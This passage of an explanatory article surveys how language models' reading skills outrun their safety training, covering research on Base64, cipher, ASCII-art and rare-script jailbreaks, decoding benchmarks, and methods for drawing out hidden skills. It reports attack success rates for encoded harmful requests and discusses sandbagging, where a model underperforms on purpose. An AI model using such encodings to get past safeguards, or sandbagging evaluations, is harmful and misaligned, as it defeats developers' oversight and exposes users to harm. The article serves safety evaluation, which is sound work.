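# Finding the Skills That Safety Training of Language Models Never Exercised

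## How a model's skills can outrun its safety training

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build it in stages. The broadest by far is pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model learns whatever skills help it predict, and nobody chooses them in advance. They include grammar and arithmetic, but also oddities found in web pages and source code, such as pictures made of keyboard characters, rare scripts, and Base64, an encoding that programmers use to pass data through channels that accept only ordinary characters. In Base64, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=".

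A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of a helpful answer. Developers therefore add instruction training, which teaches the model to do what a request asks, and safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In a common version of safety training, people or another AI model compare replies, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

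A model's refusals are useful only if they depend on whether the request is harmful. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the work of red teams, the people or programs that probe a model for failures on behalf of its developer or an evaluator. It uses the word "overkill", more usually called over-refusal, for when a model refuses an innocent question because it contains an alarming word, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process. Over-refusal complicates any test of safety training, because a model that refuses every request in some unfamiliar form may have learned nothing about harm.

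Safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples than pretraining. As a result, a model has unexercised skills, meaning skills that no safety-training example required. Many of these involve the format of a request, such as its encoding, script, language or layout. A model might therefore refuse a harmful request in plain English but answer the same request in another format it can read.

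### Capability overhang

Researchers use the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model already has but that its developers or users have not noticed, used or tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models (2024)* makes "has" more precise by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality replies across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, which excludes prompts that more or less give away the answer. The capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt would bring it out. It is therefore hard to show that a model lacks a skill, because there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried.

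A more formal definition appears in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026). Take a model M, a range of queries Q, a range of prompts P, and a score m for how well the model does on a query q under a prompt p. The capability is present if the average score clears a baseline τ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[\, m(M; q, p) \,\right] \geq \tau$$

and stays clear of it when someone slightly rewords the query or the prompt. Capabilities that prompting or steering can bring out are latent, and those that would need further training are absent. The two definitions can disagree. A skill that shows up under one prompt in fifty would count as possessed under the password-locked definition and could easily miss the average in this one. For safety the password-locked definition is probably the one to go by, since a person with a harmful request needs only one prompt that works.

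Overhangs arise partly because a developer can forecast how much a bigger model's overall prediction error will fall, but not which particular abilities the model will gain. Researchers at Anthropic described this pattern in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point, that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a by-product of more investment.

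The overhang metaphor predates the phrase. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, applies it to existing computing power that better algorithms can suddenly exploit. In mid-2020, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-3, the post *Are we in an AI overhang?* applied the word to what might follow if developers scaled such models up as much as a thousandfold. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes unnoticed skills in finished models without using the phrase. It notes that developers sometimes discover capabilities only after release and urges large research groups to scan their models for "as yet unobserved capabilities".

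The phrase "capability overhang" was in use by 12 August 2022, when Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave it a slightly different meaning in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*. They meant a system that improves steadily at many things while one missing skill holds most of them back, until some input makes all the existing abilities more effective at once. The earliest datable use in the sense of untested abilities seems to be in *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022), the 28 November 2022 issue of a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clark was commenting on a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in larger language models after smaller ones did badly at the same tasks. Clark pointed out that people knew about those 137 only because somebody had built a test for each, which leaves open what other abilities the models have that nobody has tested. Clark also wrote that the overhang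 "just gets more and more significant", which suggests that readers already knew the term, so there may well be earlier uses.

The phrase's meaning has since shifted. The podcast episode *The Capability Overhang*, following Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, uses it for the gap between what models can do and what their users get out of them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* guesses that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to draw out many of the capabilities that were easy to reach. That is plausible for tasks developers reward, such as programming, but less reassuring about skills few developers have reason to reward, such as reading an obscure script.

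An overhang matters more for safety because later training often does not erase unwanted skills. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can mask the original model's abilities in a way that simple changes easily reverse. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so the sensible starting assumption is that the model still has the older skills.

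### Two ways for safety training to fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) turned this picture into a hypothesis about why jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is a reworked request that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to withhold. The researchers proposed two causes.

One is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training, so a model can follow instructions in some inputs that fall outside the range where it learned to refuse. Base64 is their main example. Large models probably see enough of it in pretraining to follow instructions written in it, while safety training probably contains few inputs so unnatural. The model responds to the request, "but without safety considerations". They also list ciphers, Morse code, translation into other languages and unusual output structures as cases where the same thing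 could happen.

The other cause is competing objectives, which does not depend on unfamiliar formats. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. Suppose a harmful request in plain English comes with a harmless-looking rule about how to word the reply, and a refusal would break the rule. The model sometimes follows the rule instead of refusing. With one such rule, GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the crucial wording with something neutral, the figure fell to 6%.

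How to repair a model depends on the cause of the failure. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, the request doesn't trigger a refusal, and adding the missing format to safety training might fix it. If the cause is competing objectives, safety training already included many similar requests, but something else outweighs what the model learned from them, so adding more formats will not help.

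### The Base64 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI and Claude v1.3 from Anthropic in late April and early May 2023. All three models are long out of date, so the results are best read as history. The researchers used 32 harmful requests, of which 16 were the examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report. The other 16 came from Anthropic's red-teaming data and were chosen to span its categories of harm. The developers had marked all of these requests as unsafe and used them to inform safety training, so gaps in that training should have been hard to find with them.

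The researchers gave the models each request in plain form and in about thirty altered forms, with the randomness in the models' replies set to zero. They labelled the replies by hand. A reply counted as refused if the model declined, as answered if it was harmful and on topic, and as unclear otherwise. Unclear replies included those where the model had misunderstood the request, such as one that misread an enciphered question about unlicensed guns and listed websites for unlicensed fonts. The researchers did not grade accuracy, so a reply labelled as answered shows that refusal failed but may not contain usable information. They also asked one harmless question in every form to check that the model could still do ordinary work in it.

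The table gives the results for plain text and for the condition in which both the request and the reply were in Base64.

| Model | Form | Refused | Answered | Unclear | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain text | 97% | 3% | 0% | Correct |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 6% | 3% | 91% | Failed |
| GPT-4 | Plain text | 94% | 3% | 3% | Correct |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 66% | 34% | 0% | Correct |
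| Claude v1.3 | Plain text | 100% | 0% | 0% | Correct |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 56% | 38% | 6% | Failed |

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the fewest harmful Base64 requests of the three models because it could not read the encoding reliably. Its reply was unclear in 91% of cases, and it also failed the unicorn question. GPT-4 could read Base64, never gave an unclear reply, and answered about a third of the harmful requests. Yet GPT-4 was the more carefully guarded model in plain English. OpenAI reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Because the weakness appeared with the ability to read Base64, Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities emerge only at sufficient scale. However, role-play requests worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so the stronger model had lost some weaknesses while gaining others.

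GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests (34%) when both the request and the reply were in Base64. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 52%, well above the one request it answered in plain text. But most of the rise needed both encodings. GPT-4 answered three requests (9%) when only the request was in Base64 and two (6%) when only the reply was. Wei and colleagues think the encoded reply contributes because the opening of a reply influences whether the model goes on to refuse, and they note that competing-objectives attacks use the same property. The 34% is therefore probably not a pure case of mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 also still refused two thirds of the Base64 requests, so its safety training had considerable effect in that format, whether or not the training included any Base64.

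The control is also weak, because it takes many harmless questions, not one, to settle whether a model understands a format. Claude v1.3 failed the unicorn question in Base64 but answered twelve harmful requests in the same encoding, so it could clearly read at least some Base64.

ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so that "hello" becomes "uryyb". GPT-4 gave unclear responses to 62% of harmful requests in ROT13, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had with Base64. Wei and colleagues guessed that a successor to GPT-4 might read ROT13 reliably, and later measurements of decoding provide evidence about that sort of guess.

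### Patching one weakness at a time

A developer could respond by finding each weak spot and training against it. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. They report that it resisted every role-play attack they tried, including ones that worked on GPT-4, although their results tables show it answering 9% of the time under one of the four role-play forms and never under the other three. Under two of the four forms, Claude also failed the harmless unicorn question, which the researchers describe as a refusal. It seems more likely that the model had learned to reject the role-play form than to recognise harm within it.

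The resistance did not carry over to other kinds of input. Claude answered 38% of the requests in Base64, and it answered at least one altered form of each of the 32 requests. The researchers concluded that targeted training is insufficient. The test is severe because it counts any success among 28 attempts, but a deployed model faces roughly the same situation, since people can keep trying.

### Safety-capability parity

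Wei and colleagues instead recommend safety-capability parity, the aim that safety mechanisms should be able to interpret everything that the model they protect can interpret. Suppose a developer uses a small model to screen requests to a large one, and only the large one can read Base64. The filter can't interpret an encoded request, so it lets the request through to a model that can. Human reviewers also have trouble with obfuscated text unless they get help. Parity applies to the model's own refusals too, which should work in every format the model can follow.

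Wei and colleagues argue that bigger models and more data would not by themselves make safety training match a model's skills. For competing objectives, they cite how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. The training objective rewarded replies that people preferred, but it also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The objective therefore included a trade-off between safety and the older aims, and a larger model trained on the same objective would face the same trade-off. For mismatched generalisation, they argue that scale does not guarantee that safety training will spread as widely as skill does. Each new generation of models can read more formats, the formats can be combined, and the number of cases that safety training must cover could grow combinatorially.

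This is a persuasive argument against relying on scale alone, but it does not show that the gap must widen. Safety training might also generalise better in larger models. Little can be learned about that by comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, because the two differed in safety training as well as capabilities. Growing skill may also be useful for safety. When Wei and colleagues asked models to disguise a text in a way the models could themselves undo, Claude v1.3 sometimes chose Base64, and GPT-4 chose Spanish in leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers and symbols. They saw this as a danger but also as a possible way to train stronger safeguards automatically, since a model that can name the formats it reads can help extend safeguards to those formats.

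Wei and colleagues could not test the hypothesis directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their training data and the models' internals private, so the researchers could only send requests and read replies. They could not check whether the safety-training data contained any Base64, which is the central question for mismatched generalisation. They also could not examine GPT-4's internals to see whether the model represented an encoded request as harmful before answering it. They call their evidence "indirect confirmation" and ask for open replications on safety-trained models that researchers can study in detail.

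## What models can read, and how that grows with capability

A model can act on a disguised request only if it can read the format it is written in, so an evaluator needs to know which formats a model can read before testing its refusals. The basic measure is decoding ability, the share of harmless test items in a format that the model reads correctly. Decoding ability varies widely between formats and has risen fast in some.

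Part of the variation comes from tokenisation. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and passes the model a number for each one, so the model never receives the letters themselves. Common English words are mostly single tokens, because developers build the tokeniser's vocabulary from strings that occur often. The tokeniser splits unusual text into many short fragments, wherever its vocabulary allows. To decode text letter by letter, a model must have learned which letters each fragment contains.

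### Base64

A computer stores "cat" as the numbers 99, 97 and 116, which are 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100 in binary. To write this in Base64, a program splits these 24 bits into groups of six, giving 011000, 110110, 000101 and 110100, or 24, 54, 5 and 52. Each number stands for a character in a 64-character alphabet, where capital letters start at 0, lowercase letters at 26, digits at 52 and two symbols come last. So 24 is "Y", 54 is "2", 5 is "F" and 52 is "0", and "cat" becomes "Y2F0".

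Reading Base64 means reversing these steps, which is harder than swapping one letter for another. In Base64, "cat" is "Y2F0", but "a cat" is "YSBjYXQ=", because the two extra characters at the front shift the letters of "cat" to different places within their groups of three. (The equals sign fills out the last group.) Any word can therefore appear in three different forms, depending on where it starts, and a model that has memorised one form may not recognise the others.

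A model could rely on many memorised chunks, or it could have learned something closer to the regrouping itself. Random strings help distinguish these possibilities, because a model cannot have seen them before or guess them from context. Models do worse on random strings than on prose, but by autumn 2025 the better ones could decode random strings of moderate length fairly well without tools or written working. Memorised chunks are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

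How an evaluator scores the answers matters too. One wrong Base64 character damages at most two letters of the message, but one missing character shifts every later bit and turns the rest into nonsense. A test that accepts only perfect answers treats both errors alike. A common alternative counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer a into the correct text b, and scales that count d by the length of the longer string:

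$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

A perfect answer scores 1. The partial-credit score is often more useful for safety purposes, because a reader can understand a message with a few letters wrong.

### Rare scripts and Unicode variants

The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. In its usual encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two, and a character of Vai, a West African script, takes three. Many tokenisers fall back on single bytes when their vocabulary has no entry for a character, so one Vai character can take three tokens, none of which means anything alone. A model can still learn to read such a script from pretraining text, but it has less text in that script to learn from and must first assemble each character from its bytes.

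Unicode also contains many variants of ordinary letters. Its bold mathematical letters take four bytes each, so "cat" in that style takes twelve bytes instead of three. A person can see that it is the same word, but to a model the two versions are unrelated strings until training links them. Developers can use a standard procedure called compatibility normalisation to convert many variants back to plain letters before the text reaches the model. The procedure does not change the Cyrillic "а", because that is a letter of another alphabet that happens to look like the Latin one.

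An evaluator should test knowledge of a script separately from knowledge of a language. A model might read a Georgian sentence well but struggle with English written in Georgian letters, or the reverse. The well-known benchmarks for ciphers and ASCII art don't test either case, because they use English text or drawings made of plain keyboard characters.

### Ciphers

A cipher replaces or rearranges the characters of a message according to a rule. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encoded 501 harmless texts in nine ways each. The texts included news headlines, medical sentences, famous quotations and passages of Shakespeare. They asked seven models, mostly from 2024, to recover the originals. In one version of the test, the prompt included a solved example for each method.

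The table shows the share of texts that three of the models recovered exactly in that version, and the average length of the disguised text relative to the plain text, measured in tokens with GPT-4's tokeniser. The last model, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Method | What it does | Length in tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
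|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | Shifts each letter three places | 2.48× | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet | 2.44× | 90% | 17% | 88% |
| Morse | Dots and dashes | 6.90× | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon | Five As and Bs for each letter | 7.93× | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence | Reorders letters along a zigzag | 2.28× | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by amounts set by a keyword | 2.41× | 3% | 3% | 3% |
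| Playfair | Replaces pairs of letters using a keyword | 2.27× | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AES | Modern encryption with a random key | 4.77× | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RSA | Modern encryption with a public key | 13.66× | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A Caesar text has exactly as many letters as the original but needs two and a half times as many tokens, because "the" becomes "wkh" and the tokeniser has no single token for that. Maskey and colleagues argue that this inflation makes a format hard to read unless the model met the pattern often in pretraining. Morse and Bacon fit their account. Both inflate the text seven- or eightfold, yet the models read Morse, which is common on the web, and failed completely on Bacon, which is rare. But inflation explains little about the other rows. Vigenère text needs no more tokens than Caesar text, yet the models could hardly read any of it. It is hard because the same letter changes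 into different letters at different points in the message, so no single substitution table can decode it.

Some scores of zero may not show a lack of skill. Nobody can read AES without the key, so any reader should score zero on it. The researchers also limited replies to 1,536 tokens. An average Bacon text already takes about 760, which leaves little room to work through it letter by letter.

Exact-match scores also miss texts that a model partly decoded. Without solved examples, GPT-4o recovered only 12% of Atbash texts exactly, but its average similarity score was 0.51, against about 0.19 for random guesses. The errors often look like partial guesswork. GPT-4o-mini turned a sentence about patients with hypertension into one about "patience with your expectations", then got the advice about blood pressure almost right. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded a sentence about CRISPR-Cas9, the gene-editing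 tool, as one about a "blue box9" that had revolutionised genetic engineering. Accuracy also fell on Shakespeare, by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make sense if the models were relying on what English usually looks like.

### Do models read only the ciphers they met in pretraining?

Maskey and colleagues concluded from these results that models decrypt only the methods that occur in their pretraining text and "cannot generalize to arbitrary substitution of characters". If that were right, an evaluator would need to list only the codes that are common on the web.

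The researchers' own table already gives reason to doubt the claim. o4-mini scores 71 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on Atbash, although by their rough estimates it is by far the smaller model. They accept that reasoning models cope better with unfamiliar substitutions. But Atbash is a weak test of that, because it is an ancient, named cipher and descriptions of it are easy to find. o4-mini may just have recalled the rule and then applied it step by step.

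A substitution invented for the experiment is a better test. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) compared two ways of scrambling the inputs of ordinary language tasks, one reversible, because each item had its own replacement, and the other irreversible. If models merely coped with noise, the two should be equally hard. Six models did slightly better with the reversible version on all four datasets, and their internals showed signs that they were decoding the input. The small gap suggests that models can pick up a new substitution from context but make only limited progress in decoding it when they answer directly.

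If the prompt states a cipher's rule, the model doesn't have to discover it. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on a set of everyday tasks in the second half of August 2026, including ten words to decipher. The paper's example prompt numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and gives the rule of subtracting each number from 25, which is equivalent to Atbash. The model had no tools and had to return only the decoded word. Average accuracy on the cipher items was between 50% and 60%. That average covers small and older models as well as the strongest, so it doesn't show how well the best models can do, but it does show that many models in use in 2026 still could not reliably decode one word when given the rule.

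Much stronger evidence came in autumn 2026 from outside benchmark testing. In late September, AI engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter from 1809, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. Napoleon's stepson had sent the two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters to a French marshal stationed on the Adriatic, and nobody had read them since. The model produced a solution in six hours. Church pointed out that such a solution is easy to check mechanically, because a wrong key would almost certainly not produce coherent text that also fits the history.

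Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, AFP report in The Straits Times, 2026). They used general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because these texts were unsolved, the models could not have copied the answers from pretraining, and the keys were also new to them.

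That seems to contradict the older view, at least as a claim about what models can do at all. It is weaker evidence against the view as a description of quick reading, because six hours of work on one letter is a search for a key, and a chatbot does no such search when it answers an ordinary message. Pretraining also helps with the search, because a solver has to know what plausible French military prose looks like. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help with them.

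*Rashid* (2026) shows one such limit. The model received text in an unidentified language, disguised with an unknown substitution cipher, and was told to undo the cipher before translating. It averaged 36 on a scale that measures overlap with a correct translation, whereas undoing the cipher should have brought it close to 61. It seemed to rely on the word meanings and examples in the prompt without decoding the text.

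The older view was thus a fair summary of how most models in 2024 handled ciphers in a single short reply, but it no longer holds for models that have time to reason. Decoding ability depends on both the model and its reasoning budget, so a score from short replies can badly understate what the same model can decode when its user lets it think for longer.

### ASCII art

Ciphers change the characters but leave the reading order alone. ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, depends on how characters line up from one row to the next. Here is a common drawing of a cat:

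```
 /\_/\
( o.o )
 > ^ <
```

A person looking at the drawing sees ears above eyes, but a language model receives the three lines end to end, with each character in the second line seven characters after the one above it. In a larger drawing, this distance keeps changing because the lines differ in length. Tokenisation makes the columns even harder to follow because it merges neighbouring spaces and punctuation marks into tokens of various sizes, so two characters in the same column may fall in the middle of unrelated tokens.

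Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this skill with ViTC, a benchmark of letters and digits drawn in ASCII art. The basic set has 8,424 drawings, covering 36 characters in 234 styles. The prompt told the model whether to expect a letter or a digit. GPT-4 did best, with 25.19% correct. Llama 2 rose from 1% correct at 7 billion parameters to 10% at 70 billion. Solved examples in the prompt helped only a little.

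GPT-4's accuracy on strings of two to four characters was 3.26%. Most of those strings had two characters, so a model that read each character independently at GPT-4's earlier rate would have scored about 5%. Putting characters side by side seems to have made them harder to read. These models are long out of use, and the numbers are useful mainly as a baseline.

In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested models on drawings by human artists instead of letters, and they later added models from 2025. The test has 3,526 drawings of 359 things. The model chooses among four answers from the same broad group, so a picture of one animal appears with its name and the names of three other animals. Annotators removed any words from the drawings. Random guessing would score 25%, and three people who each tried 100 drawings averaged 98.3%.

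When models received the drawings as text, GPT-5 scored highest, at 55.9%. Gemini improved from 33.5% with version 1.5 Pro to 50.7% with 2.5 Pro, while the best openly released text model, DeepSeek-V3, reached only 35.9%. GPT-5 scored 87.8% when it received the same drawings as images, so it could clearly recognize the objects but had difficulty extracting their shapes from text.

Models did best on small drawings, where a few adjacent characters can be enough to identify the subject. Jia and colleagues suspect that models recognise such fragments and combine them without forming much of an overall picture. Their training results fit this. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pick the right answer did not help. Training it on written explanations of what each part of a drawing showed raised its score from 28.3% to 35.7%, but the researchers doubted that this had given it a new ability to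 see shapes.

*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark, collected 5,135 drawings in 752 classes and also offered four answers per question. Given only text, GPT-4o averaged about 80%, compared with 43.4% on ASCIIEval. The newer but smaller GPT-5-mini scored about 62%. Much of the gap between the benchmarks may come from how the wrong answers were chosen or from text left in the drawings. Models may also have seen some of the drawings in pretraining, since both teams took theirs from public galleries. Comparisons between models within one benchmark are safer than general statements about how well models read ASCII art.

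Writing in this format is a separate skill from reading it. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that models interpret layouts on a character grid well but struggle to draw them from a description. Training models to draw the layouts also improved their answers to spatial questions in plain text. An evaluator therefore has to measure reading and writing separately, especially since the 2023 Base64 results changed so much when the reply was encoded as well as the prompt.

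### Tables and other layouts

Tables pose a milder version of the same problem. When a program flattens a five-column table into a line of text, row by row, each cell ends up five cells away from the one beneath it, and the column headings get further away with every row. The model has to use the separators and the order of the cells to match each number to its heading.

Scores on ASCIIEval have a correlation of 0.78 with scores on a benchmark of questions about tables, across the models tested on both. Jia and colleagues read this as a sign of a shared skill. They may be right, but stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so some correlation would appear even if the two skills had little in common.

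Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied a model's internals to see how reading goes wrong. Their main experiment used networks of facts about films, flattened into short statements such as a title followed by its release year. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 5,000 questions, along with enough facts to answer them. They measured how far the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, concentrated on the shortest chain of facts between question and answer. They also measured how closely the model's internal representation of its answer matched the facts in the prompt.

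The model gave wrong answers least often (5.0%) when attention was spread widely and the match was close, and most often (22.2%) when attention was spread just as widely but the match was poor. Evidently, the model could attend to the right cells in the prompt and still not use them. The researchers report that the pattern extends to tables. Llama 2 is an old, small model, and each measure on its own correlated only weakly with errors, so the result is better evidence about how such failures arise than about how often current models misread a table.

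### How much skill survives a change of format

Copying out a hidden sentence is easier than solving a hard problem that has been disguised. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured the harder skill in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 transformations to the questions in five multiple-choice science benchmarks. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest surrounded the question with other material, such as a role for the model to play. Many of the transformations came from people who had been testing Anthropic's safeguards. The underlying questions and correct answers stayed the same.

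For each transformation they calculated the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappeared:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the transformation}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking set to the maximum, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

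Reading ability appears to explain a good part of the difference. In transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, decoding success correlated with the researchers' measure of task precision (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and at least one of them, judging by its name, used a rare script.

The pattern of losses supports the same conclusion. Haiku 4.5 lost about as much on questions that mainly require recall as on questions that require reasoning (between 26% and 35% on each benchmark), as one would expect if it often failed to understand the question at all. The stronger models usually understood the question, and they lost more on the benchmarks that depend on reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that keeping track of the cipher may use up some of the capacity these models need for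 the problem. With only five benchmarks, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

The headline comparison changes both the model and the amount of thinking, so the 7.7% does not show what Opus 4.6 loses when it answers quickly. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each transformation. That is a sensible way to find out what a determined user could get, but it slightly inflates the scores.

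The average also includes the nine transformations without ciphers, on which the stronger models lost little. If all 28 count equally and Opus 4.6 lost nothing on those nine, its average loss on the ciphers alone would be about 11%, which is still only a third of what Haiku 4.5 lost over the whole set.

### Why poor reading gave some protection

A model cannot help with a request it is unable to read, which is why GPT-3.5 Turbo gave so few harmful answers in Base64. Even when a model could read the request, decoding it tended to lower the quality of the answer, so someone who used a difficult format to get past refusals might get less useful help than the model could have given in plain English.

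Both effects weaken as models improve, though at different speeds in different formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already read Caesar, Atbash and Morse almost perfectly in 2024. GPT-5 still found ASCII art hard to read as text but much easier as an image, and a model with vision may receive it either way. Tools can remove the obstacle entirely, since a model that can run code can decode Base64 in a line or two, even if it can't do so unaided. A test without tools is therefore weak evidence about a product that has them.

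Safety is probably hardest to ensure when a model can read only part of a request. GPT-4o-mini failed to read the word "patients" but still gave sensible advice about blood pressure. In a harmful request, the garbled word might be the one that would have prompted a refusal, while the rest remains clear enough to answer. Maskey and colleagues therefore want safeguards to deal explicitly with text that a model only partly understands. A model that reads the whole request correctly has the information it needs to refuse, although it may not do so.

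Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers writing safety cases for the most capable models not assume that disguising a request makes the answer much worse. A low decoding score is also a poor reason to leave a format out of later tests, because the scores of OpenAI's models on the Atbash cipher rose from 17% to 88% in about a year.

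## Drawing out a skill that a model does not show

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 English sentences in the Deseret alphabet and the model reads none of them correctly. Deseret has about 40 letters, and the Mormon church promoted it in nineteenth-century Utah for spelling English by sound. In Deseret, "cat" is 𐐿𐐰𐐻. Hardly anyone uses it now, and safety training probably contains none of it. The evaluator needs to know why the model failed before crossing Deseret off the list.

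The model may lack the skill because its pretraining data contained too little Deseret. It may have the skill but need a different prompt, perhaps because it processed the letters as corrupted text. Later training may have suppressed the skill, for example by teaching the model to reply that it can't help with strange-looking input. Or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might sandbag because a prompt told it to, because its developer trained it to, or because it has picked up a goal that a low score would help it achieve.

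The evaluator can safely ignore the format only if the model lacks the skill. In the other three cases, the model can still read a harmful request in Deseret. A user could find the prompt that the evaluator missed, further training could undo the suppression, and a model that sandbags in a test may not do so in use. Even when the skill is missing, the finding applies to only one model, and a user may be able to supply the skill by pasting the alphabet into the prompt. So for a chatbot, the evaluator should count any format a user could get the model to read, even if the model did not already know the script.

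Sandbagging is probably the least likely reason for a model to fail to read an old alphabet. But it is the hardest to rule out, and researchers designed most of the experiments on hidden skills with it in mind.

### Elicitation methods in order of cost

The easiest method is to describe the format, for instance by telling the model that the text is English in the Deseret alphabet. If accuracy rises, the model could probably read the script already but had failed to recognise it, since the name alone doesn't reveal which sound each letter represents. A longer description can supply the knowledge being tested. If the prompt lists every letter with its sound, a correct answer shows only that the model can follow a table. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* makes a similar distinction for translating French words, where a prompt may fairly ask the model to imitate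 a professional translator but not include a French–English dictionary.

An evaluator can also add solved examples, such as a few Deseret sentences with their English readings. These help when the model has misunderstood the task, but each one also reveals some letters, so the model may be learning the script from them. Solved examples can also lower a model's score. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been told to underperform on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

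When a question is written in the Deseret alphabet, the evaluator can ask the model for a plain English transcript before the answer. If the answer is wrong, the transcript shows whether the model misread the question. But once the model has written the transcript, it is answering an ordinary English question, so the result may be weak evidence of how it behaves, or what it refuses, when it replies directly to the Deseret text.

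Longer reasoning and sampling many answers to each question can each uncover a skill that one short reply misses, but both take more computing time. With enough time, a model might solve the script as a puzzle, as GPT-6 Astra did with the 1809 letter, without being able to read it in the usual sense. This ability still matters for safety if users get the same amount of reasoning. Picking the best of many answers can also overstate what a user would get, because the evaluator has an answer key and the user may not.

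Tools can perform the skill for the model, as they can with Base64, so a positive result shows what the model and its tools can do together. A negative result may only mean that the model called a tool incorrectly.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations requires access to training. The evaluator trains the model on Deseret sentences with correct readings, then tests it on new sentences. This can overcome a habit of failing or refusing that no prompt would change, but it can also teach the model to read Deseret from scratch. Training a model to imitate people could make it perform worse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model may do best with strategies that no person would use. On one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did.

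Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so there have to be some successes to begin with. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe the effect for a common kind of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. For two possible answers a and b, the best outcome of training satisfies

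$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

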